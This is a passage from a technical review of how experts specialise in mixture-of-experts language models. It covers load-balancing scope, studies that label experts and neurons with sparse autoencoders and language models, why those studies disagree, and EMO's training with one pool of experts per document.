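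DeepSeek's comparison depended on the same difference in scope. For example, suppose a model has four experts, and a biology micro-batch uses only experts 1 and 2 while a law micro-batch uses only experts 3 and 4. The penalty within each micro-batch is 4 × (2 × ½ × ½) = 2. The penalty over both together is 4 × (4 × ¼ × ¼) = 1, the lowest value for balanced use.

Qiu and colleagues had the chips share their counts of how often each expert was chosen, so that the penalty covered the whole batch. With micro-batch balancing, no expert received more than 15% of the tokens in code or mathematics. With whole-batch balancing, many experts received more than 20% of the mathematics tokens. Predictions also improved. In a model with 15 billion parameters, accuracy on a set of school mathematics problems rose from 48% to 54% when the penalty covered 512 sequences instead of 16.

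They also changed the setting partway through training a smaller model. Perplexity measures prediction error, so lower is better.

| Sequences covered by the penalty | Perplexity |
|---|---|
| 2 throughout | 7.383 |
| 2, then 512 after half of training | 7.322 |
| 2, then 512 after a tenth of training | 7.283 |
| 512 throughout | 7.199 |
| 512, then 2 after half of training | 7.373 |

Switching after only a tenth of training recovered just over half of the possible gain, which fits the earlier finding that routers settle early.

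A larger scope helped because it covered more varied text. It also gives a steadier estimate of how busy each expert is, but this explained little of the gain. Qiu and colleagues tested this by calculating the penalty on only as many tokens as a micro-batch holds, drawn at random from the whole batch. This version reached a perplexity of 8.041, compared with 8.167 for micro-batch balancing and 8.038 for whole-batch balancing. Weakening the micro-batch penalty hardly helped, with 8.154 as the best result.

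Falke, Anastassacos and colleagues (2026) reached the same conclusion in *MoE Routing Testbed*, using small models trained on Wikipedia in eight languages with different scripts. Across 98 configurations, the amount of text mattered more than the balancing method. The benefit carried over to a model with 9.6 billion parameters and was largest on specialised text such as mathematics. In the small models, the benefit disappeared when a strict limit on tokens per expert forced the layer to skip the excess tokens.

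Developers have since changed how they balance load across experts. According to *Seeing but Not Thinking* (2026), Qwen3 balances over the whole batch, and DeepSeek-V3 relies on bias terms. The EMO team found that micro-batch balancing made training unstable, because their model keeps each document within a limited group of experts. *Supercharging Olmo-core for Efficient and Scalable MoE Training* (2026), on software for training such models, treats the scope of balancing as part of the training objective and separates it from the batch size used for learning.

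Micro-batch balancing can prevent experts from specialising by subject, but widening the scope of balancing evidently isn't enough to make them do so. In the models that Qiu and colleagues balanced over the whole batch, Chinese law and Chinese literature shared many of their busiest experts with general Chinese text, and few experts stood out for general English text. These experts seem to specialise by language, code and mathematics much more than by subject within a language.

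### More topics than experts

The sparse autoencoders that Lasy and colleagues used for the smaller gpt-oss model have 4,096 features for every expert in a layer. If each feature stood for a narrow topic and each topic had one expert, the average expert would have to cover 4,096 topics. Experts could still divide the work by broad subject, since anatomy, diseases and surgery could all go to the same expert. The calculation also doesn't apply in the same way to groups of experts, because there are far more possible groups than experts.

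Lasy and colleagues offer two reasons why unrelated topics would share an expert. One is load balancing over small amounts of text, as described above. They frame this in terms of batch size, but a large batch doesn't help if each chip calculates the penalty on only its own few sequences.

Another proposed reason is that superposition, in which features share neurons, causes little interference when those features rarely occur together. Suppose anatomy and disease each come up in 1% of tokens, and half of the anatomy tokens also involve disease. The two then coincide in 0.5% of tokens. If Java also comes up in 1% of tokens, independently of anatomy, it coincides with anatomy in 0.01%, one-fiftieth as often. An expert that handles anatomy and Java would rarely need to do both at once, so training might favour that pairing over anatomy and disease.

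One premise of this argument, that features compete for space only if they share an expert, holds up in small networks. In *Sparsity and Superposition in Mixture of Experts*, Chaudhari, Nuer and Thorstenson (2025) compared an ordinary network with six dimensions to one with three experts of two dimensions each. Both had to represent 20 artificial features. In the ordinary network any feature could interfere with any other, but features in different experts didn't interfere at all, so it matters which features share an expert. However, the features occurred independently, so no pair was more closely related than any other, and the experiment can't show whether a router tends to group unrelated ones. Chaudhari and colleagues themselves conclude that experts form around coherent combinations of features if training starts from suitable values.

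Roller, Sukhbaatar and colleagues (2021) tested the grouping directly in *Hash Layers For Large Sparse Models*. They replaced the router with a fixed table that assigned every word or word piece to one of 64 experts, and trained the models on Reddit discussions.

| How the table assigned tokens | Perplexity |
|---|---|
| No separate experts | 24.90 |
| Similar tokens to the same expert | 23.90 |
| At random | 23.22 |
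| Similar tokens to different experts | 23.17 |

Grouping similar tokens was clearly worse than assigning them at random, as the interference argument predicts, but deliberately separating them was only 0.05 better than random. Roller and colleagues offer a different explanation, that telling similar tokens apart takes fine distinctions, and a model has more capacity for these if the tokens go to different experts. Their test was also about similar tokens, while a subject contains many dissimilar ones.

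Other results support keeping related material together. Falke and colleagues built a reference router that sent the most recognisable half of the tokens to experts reserved for their language and left the other half to learned routing. It beat every fully learned router they tested. The interference argument implies that German and Thai should share an expert, because they rarely occur together, but separate experts did better. Routing all the tokens by language gave the worst result, presumably because digits, punctuation and names belong to no particular language.

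At a larger scale, *Scaling Expert Language Models with Unsupervised Domain Discovery* (2023) sorted documents into clusters and trained a separate language model on each. With the same total amount of training, these models together always beat a single model trained on everything, even when only the best-matching one processed a text. The result shows that dividing text by topic can be efficient, but it is weak evidence about how a layer should divide tokens, because these are whole language models that process whole documents.

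The strongest evidence that experts mix unrelated topics also weakens the interference argument. Lasy and colleagues took the 20 features that best predicted each expert's use and grouped them by meaning. They found about 11 groups per expert, compared with one for a single subject and 16.6 for a random selection. If routers actively kept related topics apart, the number should be higher than 16.6. Experts apparently mix topics, but less than chance would. The shortage of experts and narrow balancing could produce this pattern without any preference for unrelated topics.

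### Three patterns that are hard to interpret

Knowing that hidden states determine the scores doesn't make the choices easy to predict, as three experiments by Wang and colleagues show.

For the first, they took solutions to 30 problems from the February 2025 Harvard–MIT Mathematics Tournament, written by 60 models, and ran them through three mixture-of-experts models. For each solution, they listed the busiest experts that together handled 80% of the processing. The lists for solutions to the same problem by different models had a Jaccard similarity of about 0.6, which for two lists of 12 experts would mean nine in common. Solutions to different problems by the same model overlapped about as much, and repeated solutions to the same problem by the same model overlapped far more.

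So who wrote a solution mattered about as much to routing as which problem it solved. But every text in the comparison was competition mathematics, so the experiment doesn't test whether experts separate subjects. It suggests that within one subject, routing reflects both the content of a text and its writing style, which is also a human category.

The second experiment recorded which experts Ling-mini, another mixture-of-experts model, used while reading prompts and while writing its answers. One pair of prompts covered different concepts in the same style, another requested the same concept in plain or mathematical language, and a third requested solutions to competition problems in different languages. Ling-mini used nearly the same experts for both prompts in each pair. During the answers, expert use stayed similar for some pairs and diverged sharply for others, and routing on the prompts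 did not predict which. The sample is small, but it suggests that studies that record routing only on prompts, as the Standing Committee study did, may miss differences that appear during the answers.

The third result comes from the late layers of gpt-oss-20b, where a question from Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions, used almost the same experts as a Wikipedia passage about the history of Wimbledon. The choice of experts differed only once the model started to write. Wang and colleagues then removed 20 of the 32 experts from each of the last two layers, keeping the 12 that a single handwritten paragraph had used most. The prediction error rose by less than 10% on prompts about four different topics, but it rose substantially on the model's answers, so the removed experts mattered for the answers.

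The researchers suspect that the chat format causes this effect. Whatever the topic, the model begins its answers with the same reasoning marker and then a phrase such as "We need to", and the last layers may already be preparing that opening. Removing the chat format reduced the effect, and ERNIE-4.5, a model without a reasoning phase, didn't show it to a comparable degree. This explanation works well for the last token of a prompt, but it is less clear why the model would be preparing the start of an answer while processing tokens in the middle of a passage about tennis.

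### Does geometry only move the question?

The geometric account explains routing by hidden states but leaves the hidden states unexplained. Wang and colleagues largely accept this objection. They conclude that understanding expert specialisation is at least as hard as understanding hidden states, which is an open problem for ordinary models too.

Their own data strengthen the objection. They compared 100 general web texts with 100 mathematical ones in the middle layer of five models. Texts from different collections had less similar hidden states than texts from the same one, and texts with less similar hidden states tended to use different experts. Hidden states therefore differ by subject, at least when the categories are this broad, and some of that difference reaches the router. Mathematical notation may account for part of the difference, as it may for the arXiv results described earlier.

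Every linear router satisfies the bound, including one that sorts perfectly by subject, so the bound can't explain why real routers don't sort that way. A router can sort by subject only if subject is a large enough part of the hidden state and the router responds to it strongly enough to change which experts rank highest. Both depend on training. Balancing over small batches weakens the router's response to subject. This is the best-supported cause, because changing the amount of text over which load was balanced changed the specialisation. It is still unclear why routers don't follow subjects more closely when the penalty covers the whole batch.

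The geometric account is still useful because it shows that a router can use only what the hidden state contains and has no separate means of recognising subjects. The hidden state includes context, as the test with different senses of a word showed, and context can have a large effect on routing. *Geometric Routing Enables Causal Expert Control in Mixture of Experts* (2026) reports that 86% of the experts that processed an identical token changed with the context. But the hidden state also mixes meaning with grammar, style, format and whatever the model is about to write.

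## What single experts and neurons respond to

Counts by subject start from a fixed list of subjects. Three studies from 2026 instead look at what an expert responds to and name it afterwards. A fourth examines the neurons inside the experts. The results seem to conflict. One study finds that most experts have a single narrow task and another finds about 11 topics per expert, although both tested OLMoE.

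### Labelling whole experts

Herbst and colleagues argue that each expert performs a narrow task, rather than being a subject specialist or a simple word detector. Their clearest case is expert 17 in the last layer of OLMoE. It is active inside LaTeX formulas and makes closing brackets more likely to come next. This task is the same whether the formula comes from physics or economics.

To find such tasks, they ran 2 million tokens of the Pile through the models in passages of 32 tokens and looked for the tokens on which each expert had the most effect. Their measure of effect is

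wᵢ × ‖Eᵢ(h)‖

which is the router's weight for the expert times the length of the expert's output. An expert that the router selects but that adds almost nothing gets a low value. For each expert, they kept the 40 passages with the highest peaks. Gemini 3 Flash, a language model, read 20 of these, along with the three tokens that the expert promoted most, and wrote a one-sentence label. The same model then judged whether the label fitted 20 other passages, of which 10 came from the expert's top 40 and 10 from other experts.

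The score for each label is

F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

Precision, P, is the share of the judge's accepted passages that belong to the expert. Recall, R, is the share of the expert's passages that the judge accepted. Most experts scored above 0.8, many in Qwen3 scored above 0.9, and the LaTeX expert scored 1.0. Other labels were just as narrow. An expert in an early layer of OLMoE completes chemical names after fragments such as "amine", and one near the end completes the rules of role-playing games, such as by expanding "DR" to "Damage Reduction".

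These scores describe only the extremes of what an expert does. Two million tokens make 62,500 passages, but each label is based on and tested on the same top 40. A label could fit those 40 perfectly and miss almost everything else the expert handles.

Herbst and colleagues also tested the labels on new text. For each of 30 OLMoE experts, Gemini used only the label to write 20 examples, each with a trigger word that should activate the expert and a target word that the expert should promote. In "the elephant in the room", the trigger is the second "the" and the target is "room". In most cases the expert was among the eight largest contributors to the target word. OLMoE uses only eight experts per token, so an expert needs little more than to be selected by the router to reach the top eight. However, a randomly chosen expert would be selected only 12.5% of the time, so the labels have some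 predictive value. The control provides weaker evidence. On text written for other experts, the router left the expert out in 80% of cases, which the researchers count as confirmation, but it would leave out a randomly chosen expert for 87.5% of tokens.

Their last argument doesn't rely on written labels. They sorted the model's vocabulary into clusters, using the model's own output numbers, and measured how far the words each expert promotes differ from the layer's average. In late layers the difference was much larger with 5,000 clusters than with 10, and they conclude that these experts perform narrow tasks rather than cover broad subjects. But merging clusters hides any differences inside them, so this kind of measure will tend to be higher for finer clusters even if an expert covers all of biology. The broad clusters also aren't subjects. Their examples include word stems at 10 clusters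 and three-digit numbers at 50, while economic terms appear only at 1,000 and bees at 5,000. The result shows that late experts promote distinctive words, which could be true of experts in narrow tasks or in broad subjects.

### Features that decide which expert runs

Lasy and colleagues ask what makes the router select an expert in the first place. An expert runs if its score beats a threshold set by its competitors, so they define a margin

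mᵢ = gᵢ − τᵢ

where gᵢ is the expert's score and τᵢ is the k-th highest score among the other experts. The toy layer from the first section had scores of 2.0, 1.0, 0.5 and −1.0, with two experts per token. Expert 2 has a margin of 1.0 − 0.5 = 0.5 and runs. Expert 3 has a margin of 0.5 − 1.0 = −0.5 and doesn't.

They estimated how much each sparse autoencoder feature adds to the margin and preferred features that add more when the expert runs than when it doesn't. A language model described each expert's 20 strongest features, and the researchers sorted the descriptions into about 50 clusters. This gave the figure of about 11 groups per expert mentioned earlier (11.3 in layer 20 of the smaller gpt-oss model and 10.8 in the last layer of OLMoE).

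Their prediction of 1 for a single-subject expert is fair for a narrow topic, but one cluster in 50 is much narrower than a school subject. If an expert draws its features evenly from m clusters, the number that should turn up among 20 features is

m × (1 − (1 − 1/m)²⁰)

| Clusters the expert covers | Clusters expected among 20 features |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 |
| 3 | 3.0 |
| 5 | 4.9 |
| 10 | 8.8 |
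| 15 | 11.2 |
| 50 | 16.6 |

If 16 school subjects shared the 50 clusters evenly, each would cover about three, so an expert for exactly one subject should score about 3. The observed score of 11 corresponds to about 15 clusters, nearly a third of the total. Even on this more generous prediction, the average expert is too mixed to be a subject specialist.

The chance figure of 16.6 clusters is correct only if all the clusters are the same size. Suppose 10 of the 50 clusters each held 8% of the features and the remaining 40 each held 0.5%. A random draw of 20 features would cover only about 11.9 clusters, and the experts would be barely more coherent than chance. The true figure depends on the cluster sizes, so it is unclear how far the experts are from a random mixture.

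Two other choices may make the experts look more mixed than they are. Each feature can appear on only one expert's list, so if a feature for medical diagnosis supports three experts, weaker features replace it on two of their lists. The cluster counts also come from the deepest layer tested in each model, but Bandarkar and colleagues found the largest differences between subjects in the middle layers.

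The paper's sample explanation is for expert 2 in layer 12, a middle layer of gpt-oss. The researchers picked this expert at random, and no single school subject covers all its features. One is active on "bruised" and other words for injuries, another on diodes and resistors, and others on the endings of brand names and the notation of code and science.

### Features that experts help to produce

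The router may select an expert for many kinds of token while the expert has a strong effect on only a few of them. *SAE Interprets MoE* therefore measures contribution. It uses a sparse autoencoder trained on the output of a layer, which is the weighted sum of what the experts produce. When feature i is active, its strength is a linear function of that output, so it splits exactly into one term per expert:

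zᵢ = Σⱼ wⱼ (Uᵢ · Eⱼ(h)) + bᵢ

Here Uᵢ is the autoencoder's row of numbers for feature i, wⱼ is the router's weight for expert j, and bᵢ is a constant. The dot stands for the same multiply-and-add step that produces the router's scores.

Suppose three experts have router weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and their outputs multiplied by Uᵢ give 1, 6 and −1. Multiplying each weight by its matching value gives terms of 0.5, 1.8 and −0.2. Adding these to a constant of −0.1 gives the feature a strength of 2.0. The study ignores negative terms, because a large one would have switched the feature off and kept it out of the data. Expert 2 therefore supplies 1.8 of the remaining 2.3, or 78%. Ranking by router weight would put expert 1 first, and simply counting the experts would treat all three alike.

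The researchers averaged these shares over 1.5 billion tokens in three layers of Qwen3-30B-A3B, with about a million features per layer. They count an expert as dominant for a feature if its average share is at least 20%. In layer 30, 62% of features had exactly one dominant expert and another 23% had two. On a given token, the largest contributor to a feature supplied 51% on average, while the largest router weight was only 23%. Picking the largest contributor on each token explains part of that contrast, since the largest of eight randomly varying values will be well above their average. The dominance figures are better evidence because the researchers averaged each expert's share before applying the threshold.

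For each expert in layer 30, GPT-5.5 then described up to 2,000 of the features that the expert dominates. For four experts, it also judged how many of the descriptions fitted a theme.

| Expert | Theme | Share of its features | Share among other experts' features |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | Java development | 86.7% | 1.9% |
| 57 | Front-end web development | 78.6% | 3.5% |
| 1 | Geometry | 78.1% | 2.0% |
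| 76 | Arithmetic and polynomials | 59.1% | 6.7% |

These splits are finer, and the first three are fairly clean. But the table doesn't show that expert 50 handles most of the model's Java. Its sample has about 1,730 Java features, while the other 127 experts have up to 254,000 sampled features between them, and 1.9% of that is about 4,800. So as many as three quarters of the sampled Java features may belong to other experts. GPT-5.5 labelled one of these, expert 47, "Chinese Java source code and technical documentation". The percentages also count a feature that is active once in a million tokens the same as one that is active in every sentence, so they don't measure which subjects the expert processes most often.

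Expert 72 shows how much a list of tokens can leave out. Its router weight is highest on "the", "and", "of" and similar words, as with the hypothetical expert for common words and biological terms described earlier. But its features fall into two groups, one about algorithms and the other about exercise and health. One feature is active only on the "<=" sign in the loop of a binary search (a method for finding an item in a sorted list), but a list of tokens would show only the sign.

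GPT-5.5 also gave each of the 128 experts a short label and sorted the labels into 11 groups. Computing has 28 experts, mathematics and reasoning 20, and applied science 18. Three groups, with 36 experts between them, aren't subjects at all:

- text form, with 21 experts for things such as punctuation, page layout and garbled characters
- language, with 8 experts for things such as idioms and first-person dialogue
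- names and identifiers, with 7 experts

The grouping is approximate. The computing group includes an expert for code indentation, which is closer to text form, and the text form group includes an expert for Python solutions. Art appears in one of the 128 labels, alongside animals.

The researchers suspect that computing and mathematics get so many experts because they made up much of Qwen3's training data, but its developers haven't published the proportions of each subject. The text used for the study could also skew the result, since a quarter of the autoencoder's training text was written-out reasoning. The autoencoder works worst at layer 30, where it fails to reproduce 25% of the variation in the layer's output, compared with 13% in layer 4 and 8% in layer 46.

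### Different neurons inside the same expert

An expert that handles several subjects might use the same neurons for all of them or different neurons for each. Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Mixture-of-Experts Language Models Beyond Expert Boundaries*, tested this in six models. They score the importance of neuron n for a collection of text as

Iₙ = ‖dₙ‖ × √(Σ (w aₙ)²)

where aₙ is the neuron's activity on a token, w is the router's weight for its expert on that token, and ‖dₙ‖ is the length of the list of numbers through which the neuron affects the expert's output. The sum runs over all the tokens in the text. A neuron scores zero on any token that the router sends elsewhere.

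The text was divided into nine groups. Chat, mathematics, medicine and Chinese each had one group of ordinary text and one of multiple-choice questions, and code had only ordinary text. The researchers took two samples of 64 documents from each group and selected the top 6.25% of neurons in each layer for each sample, which is 6,144 of 98,304 in Qwen3. In that model, two samples from the same group shared 66% of the selected neurons, or about 4,060, and samples from different groups shared 16%, or about 1,000. Two random selections would share about 384. Across the six models, the overlap was 58–74% within a group and 15–24% between groups.

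Between 28% and 40% of a group's top neurons were important for that group alone. These exclusive neurons sit in experts that also serve other groups, but they aren't spread evenly. For a given group, 13–23% of all experts held 66–83% of the exclusive neurons, and the router sent those experts more of that group's text. This fits the mild subject preferences seen in many counts.

Different routing can't explain the whole difference. If every expert ranked its neurons in the same order for every text, the overlap between groups could be as high as 29–49%, given how many neurons each expert contributed. The actual overlap was about half that. An expert that handles both code and medicine therefore uses partly different neurons for each, which counting the selected experts would not show.

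When Zhou and colleagues repeated the comparison using only the 6 to 11 token types that occurred in every sample, the gap between within-group and between-group overlap kept 74–91% of its size. Vocabulary therefore doesn't explain most of the gap either. This is evidence that the neurons respond to context, even on tokens that all the groups share.

Task format also divides the neurons. On average across four ways of setting the cut-off, ordinary text and multiple-choice questions on the same content shared 35% of their top neurons. Two samples from the same group shared 61% if they were ordinary text and 67% if they were multiple-choice questions. The average for all pairs of groups was about 17%, so format matters a lot, though less than content and format together. The two formats come from different datasets, and the multiple-choice questions for mathematics include general science,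 so the comparison isn't clean. Another problem is that "Chinese" is a language, not a subject. In OLMoE, which saw little Chinese in training, the two Chinese groups shared 61% of their top neurons, more than any other pair.

Pruning gives some evidence that the model depends on these neurons. When the team removed half of Qwen3's neurons, keeping those with the highest total importance across 11 kinds of text, the model's score on a set of programming problems fell to 4.0%. It scored 66.8% when they kept the same number of neurons but chose them using only the five groups of ordinary text.

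The findings above are about sets of neurons. Only 10–24% of single neurons were at least twice as important for one of the nine groups as for any other. Of these, 75–85% were most important for the same group in the second sample.

Herbst and colleagues are more optimistic about single neurons. They tested 58 concepts in 12 models and found that one neuron in a mixture of experts could often detect a concept that an ordinary model spread over many neurons. But they report the best result for each concept, chosen from 1,024 experts in OLMoE and only 32 layers in OLMo-7B, an ordinary model. Searching more candidates makes it more likely to find a good neuron. The concepts were also formal ones, such as adjectives, LaTeX superscripts, function calls and capital letters. None was a school subject, so the test can't show whether a neuron handles biology.

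### Why the studies seem to disagree

Findings conflict most sharply on OLMoE. Herbst and colleagues report F1 scores above 0.8 for most experts, but Lasy and colleagues applied the same labelling method to the same model and got an average F1 score of 0.305.

Much of this comes from the scoring. A judge that marks every passage as belonging to the expert has perfect recall, and its precision equals the share of passages that do belong. If that share is p, the judge's F1 is 2p/(1 + p). Herbst's test uses 10 passages that belong and 10 that don't, so p is 0.5. Lasy's uses 15 that belong and 85 that don't, so p is 0.15, which is closer to how often the router selects an expert.

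| Judge | F1 with 10 and 10 | F1 with 15 and 85 |
|---|---|---|
| Accepts everything | 0.67 | 0.26 |
| Accepts 80% of the right passages and 20% of the wrong ones | 0.80 | 0.55 |
| Accepts 90% of the right passages and 10% of the wrong ones | 0.90 | 0.73 |

So a label that scores 0.8 on the first test can score 0.55 on the second without being any worse. The rest of the gap probably comes from how the passages were chosen and how strict the judge was. Lasy and colleagues use any passage in which the router selects the expert, while Herbst and colleagues use those in which the expert has the strongest effect. A label that describes the strongest cases will miss many ordinary ones, and 19% of the OLMoE labels in the rerun were so narrow that they scored exactly zero.

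The stricter test is a better guide to what an expert does most of the time. On that test, Herbst's method did slightly worse on OLMoE than a simple list of each expert's 100 most frequent tokens, which scored 0.342. Lasy and colleagues' own method, which builds each explanation from 45 features, scored 0.60 on OLMoE and 0.49 on gpt-oss. Both scores are well above 0.26, but they leave a lot unexplained. In one version for gpt-oss, precision was 0.47, so the judge was wrong about more than half of the passages it accepted.

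*SAE Interprets MoE* may find more specialised experts because it measures what an expert contributes, rather than what the router selects it for. The router could send an expert text about both injuries and diodes, but the expert could have a strong effect on only one of them. Lasy's features would then show a mixture while the contribution measure showed a specialist, and both would be accurate.

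Qwen3 has 128 experts per layer, compared with 64 in OLMoE and 32 in the smaller gpt-oss, so each of its experts could respond to a narrower range of inputs. Herbst's labels scored highest on Qwen3, which is consistent with this. But although OLMoE has twice as many experts as gpt-oss, its features fell into only slightly fewer clusters, 10.8 compared with 11.3. Running Lasy's cluster count on Qwen3 would be the most direct way to separate the effect of the model from that of the measure.

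The most memorable examples are unusually clean. *SAE Interprets MoE* reports the share of on-theme features for only 4 of 128 experts, and even among those the lowest share is 59%. The Java expert is real, but its 86.7% is not a good guide to what is typical of the layer.

### Whether the labels put human categories back in

All three labelling studies use a language model to name what they find, and language models learned their categories from text people wrote. If an expert's label matches a human category, the match may come from the labelling model rather than the expert.

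Herbst and colleagues describe an expert in layer 24 of Qwen3 that is active on explanations and general truths in technical, business and everyday text. Some of its top passages mentioned Murphy's Law or Socrates, and Gemini labelled it as handling connectors in "philosophical, legal, or logical propositions and laws". The label described something close to a subject, although the expert's activity cut across subjects. It scored only 0.30 because the judge rejected most of the expert's other passages. An OLMoE expert was active before ordinary verbs, but Gemini called them verbs of achievement. Every passage the judge accepted was right, but it accepted only one in ten.

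The test exposed these errors because the remaining top passages fell outside the label. It would miss the same error if all 40 passages came from one subject. It would also miss a label that gives a familiar name to a category with slightly different boundaries, because the same model writes and judges the label and would probably draw the boundaries in the same place both times.

*SAE Interprets MoE* uses GPT-5.5 to describe features, judge themes, label experts and group the labels. Several of the instructions encourage tidy answers. GPT-5.5 must find a single theme for each feature, preferably stated in two to six words. When it labels an expert, it sees only how often each word occurs in the descriptions, may ignore the rarer words, and must keep the label to nine words or fewer. The instructions also state that "a few" experts carry several unrelated themes, which indicates how many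 to expect. An expert with two themes is then grouped by its main one, so expert 72 counts as computing and its fitness features disappear from the totals.

The instructions allow for experts that specialise in something other than a subject, and they let the model call a feature uninterpretable. GPT-5.5 placed 36 experts outside any subject, so it wasn't forcing every expert into a school subject.

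Some of the evidence doesn't depend on labels. The researchers calculated which pairs of experts dominate the same features before anyone had described them. In 19 of the 20 pairs with the most overlap in layer 30, both experts were in the same group, compared with 13% of all pairs. The shared features influenced both experts' labels, which explains some of the agreement, but they typically made up only 12% of each expert's set. Zhou's neuron overlaps don't depend on a labelling model either, though people chose the nine groups of text in advance.

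Lasy and colleagues checked their judge model against two people on 150 passages. The people agreed with each other 81% of the time and with the model 86% of the time. This shows that the model applies a label much as a person would, but it can't show that the label describes the expert correctly, because the people and the model share the same categories. A better control would be to give the labelling model random mixtures of features from many experts and see how often it still produced a tidy label.

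### Where the findings fall among the five relations

On a strict reading, 13 of the 128 labels from Qwen3's layer 30 join themes with no obvious connection, such as "programming string manipulation and recipes", "Python competitive programming and Star Wars" and "Christian theology and role-playing game mechanics". This count is rough, and one of the 13 belongs to the groups that aren't subjects.

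| Relation to school subjects | Experts | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Matching or finer split | About 80 | Java and Android programming |
| Cross-cutting split | About 35 | Sentence endings and punctuation |
| Bundle | About 13 | Algorithms and fitness |
| Unnamed category | No count | Possibly markets and weather |

Very few of the 80 experts match a whole subject. The expert for chemistry terminology comes close, but another handles chemical notation along with algebra. Most cover only part of a subject. Some, including those for code syntax and for "conditional reasoning and self-correction", would move to the cross-cutting row under a stricter definition.

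The number of bundles is probably too low because the instructions discourage them. Lasy's result suggests that bundles are normal in gpt-oss and OLMoE, at least for the features that determine selection. A router may well collect unrelated topics in one expert, for reasons already described, such as narrow load balancing. Zhou's results on neurons indicate that such an expert can keep its topics partly separate inside.

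Nobody has counted the categories that lack a human name, because every method here requires a name as its last step. A label-writer that meets a coherent but unnamed category has to choose a nearby human category, list the parts as if they were unrelated, or give up. For example, GPT-5.5 labelled expert 39 "financial market news and weather forecasts", which may be a single category described as two topics. Both kinds of text report quantities that rise and fall and predict what they will do next, and a neighbouring label in the same layer is "temporal and comparative framing of growth and change". This connection is only a guess, but it could be tested by giving the model epidemic reports or tide tables, which share the pattern but neither of the topics, and checking whether expert 39 contributes to those as well.

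## Training experts to follow subjects

Standard training doesn't reward an expert for keeping to one subject, so the weak specialisation in most models may come from the training rather than the design. Several teams have tested this by changing the training, and they differ in how much of the division between experts they specify. EMO uses only the boundaries between documents, other methods use subject labels or give each expert its own dataset, and one model bases its modules on brain networks.

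### One pool of experts per document

Wang, Bhagia and Min designed EMO around the observation that the words in a document usually share a topic. During training, all the tokens in a document must choose their experts from one pool. The layer first turns the router's scores into a list of probabilities pₜ for each token, then averages these over the document's T tokens:

p̄ = (1/T) Σ pₜ

The d experts with the highest averages form the pool. The layer sets every other expert's probability to zero, rescales the pool's probabilities to add up to 1, and picks each token's k experts from the pool.

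Suppose a layer has four experts, uses one per token and allows two per document. A biology text contains these three tokens:

| Token | Expert 1 | Expert 2 | Expert 3 | Expert 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "the" | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.6 |
| "enzyme" | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| "binds" | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Average | 0.33 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.27 |

The pool consists of experts 1 and 2. A standard router would send "the" to expert 4, but here it goes to expert 2. In a contract with a different pool, "the" would go to yet another expert, which makes it hard for any expert to specialise in grammatical articles. An expert for "the" could still be in every pool, but the balancing penalty discourages the resulting overload. The penalty has to cover many documents at once, for the reasons given earlier.

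The pool size d is random for each document, between k and the full number of experts. In shorter training runs with d fixed at 32, the model did badly with any other number of experts. With all experts available, it scored 33.6 on the MMLU exam, compared with 38.1 when d varied during training.

### Removing most of the experts

The EMO team also trained a standard model with the same architecture on the same data for comparison. Both models have 14 billion parameters and use 1 billion of them for each token. Each layer has 128 experts, including one that processes every token. The team trained both models on 1 trillion tokens, then on 50 billion in a final phase.

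If a subject has its own group of experts, the model should be able to answer questions on that subject without the other experts. For each exam subject, the researchers ran sample questions through the model, ranked the experts in each layer by average probability, and deleted all but the highest-ranked. With 25% of the experts left, EMO lost about 1 percentage point and the standard model about 10. With 12.5% left, they lost about 3 and 15 points.

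The complete standard model scores 42.4% on MMLU and guessing scores 25%, so a loss of 15 points leaves the model barely better than guessing. A more elaborate method of choosing which experts to keep didn't prevent the large drop, so the problem was probably not just a poor choice of experts.

Wang, Bhagia and Min also took the standard model after its trillion tokens and applied the document pools only in the final phase.

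| Experts kept | EMO's MMLU score | Score with pools only in the final phase |
|---|---|---|
| 128 | 42.8 | 42.3 |
| 64 | 42.5 | 41.3 |
| 32 | 41.4 | 38.8 |
| 16 | 39.9 | 35.4 |
| 8 | 36.1 | 32.1 |

The late change affected only about 5% of training, yet the loss with 32 experts was 3.5 points instead of about 10. Earlier experiments found that routers tend to settle early, but this result suggests that a strong enough constraint can still reorganise them.

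On MMLU's "other" category, a mixture of leftover subjects, small groups of EMO's experts scored below models of the same size that the team had trained from scratch. The team leaves this category out of its averages, which makes EMO's results look slightly better. But the low scores also support the main claim, since a small group of experts should struggle with mixed questions if each group covers only some subjects.

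The complete models compare as follows:

| Test | Standard model | EMO |
|---|---|---|
| Nine multiple-choice tests | 63.9 | 63.1 |
| Five tests with written answers | 59.7 | 57.9 |
| MMLU | 42.4 | 42.8 |
| MMLU-Pro, a harder version | 19.3 | 18.5 |
| School mathematics problems | 13.9 | 12.0 |

EMO scores lower than the other model on four of the five rows, and it scored lower on the same four when the EMO team trained both models on 130 billion tokens. The team describes the two as matching, but EMO probably does perform slightly worse. The relative gap is largest on the mathematics problems, where EMO gets about one-seventh fewer right.

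### Topics instead of prepositions

To see what the groups of experts had in common, the researchers took the first 100 tokens of 12,000 documents and sorted them into 32 clusters by their routing probabilities. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant, wrote a short description of each cluster. The standard model's clusters were the grammatical ones described earlier, such as prepositions. EMO's clusters included health and wellness, US politics and elections, news reporting, and reviews of films, music and books.

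The standard model also appears to have balanced its load over many documents, but its clusters still followed grammar. This is further evidence that balancing over many documents isn't enough to make routers sort by subject.

Training forces the tokens of a document to use similar experts, so they predictably tend to fall into one cluster. Different documents on the same topic also share experts, which is more informative because the pools could have formed around writing style or page layout instead. Some of them may have, since EMO's clusters look more like newspaper sections than university departments and include news reporting and reviews, which can cover any subject.

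One cluster, which has no counterpart in either, contains the first token of each document, where the model has no context. By the second token, the model has usually switched to a pattern that stays stable for the rest of the text.

The researchers also compared the models using WebOrganizer's 24 domains, a test that doesn't depend on Claude's descriptions. They averaged the router's activity over each domain's documents, 20 million in all, and measured how similar the averages were. On a scale where 1 means identical proportions, most pairs of domains scored above 0.6 in the standard model and below 0.4 in EMO. Related domains also used more similar experts than unrelated ones. The separation was clearest in later layers, whereas studies of other models found the largest subject differences in the middle layers.

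These results describe groups of experts, and a single expert in EMO may still handle several subjects. The same expert could belong to the pools for health, cooking and sport, in which case an observer could identify the topic from the whole group but not from any one member.

### Whether people still supply the categories

The EMO team says the method needs no human-defined categories. This is true in the sense that nobody gives the model a list of subjects, says how many there should be, or marks which documents belong together. The team objects that such labels are ambiguous and hard to obtain for a whole training corpus, and that they build in people's biases.

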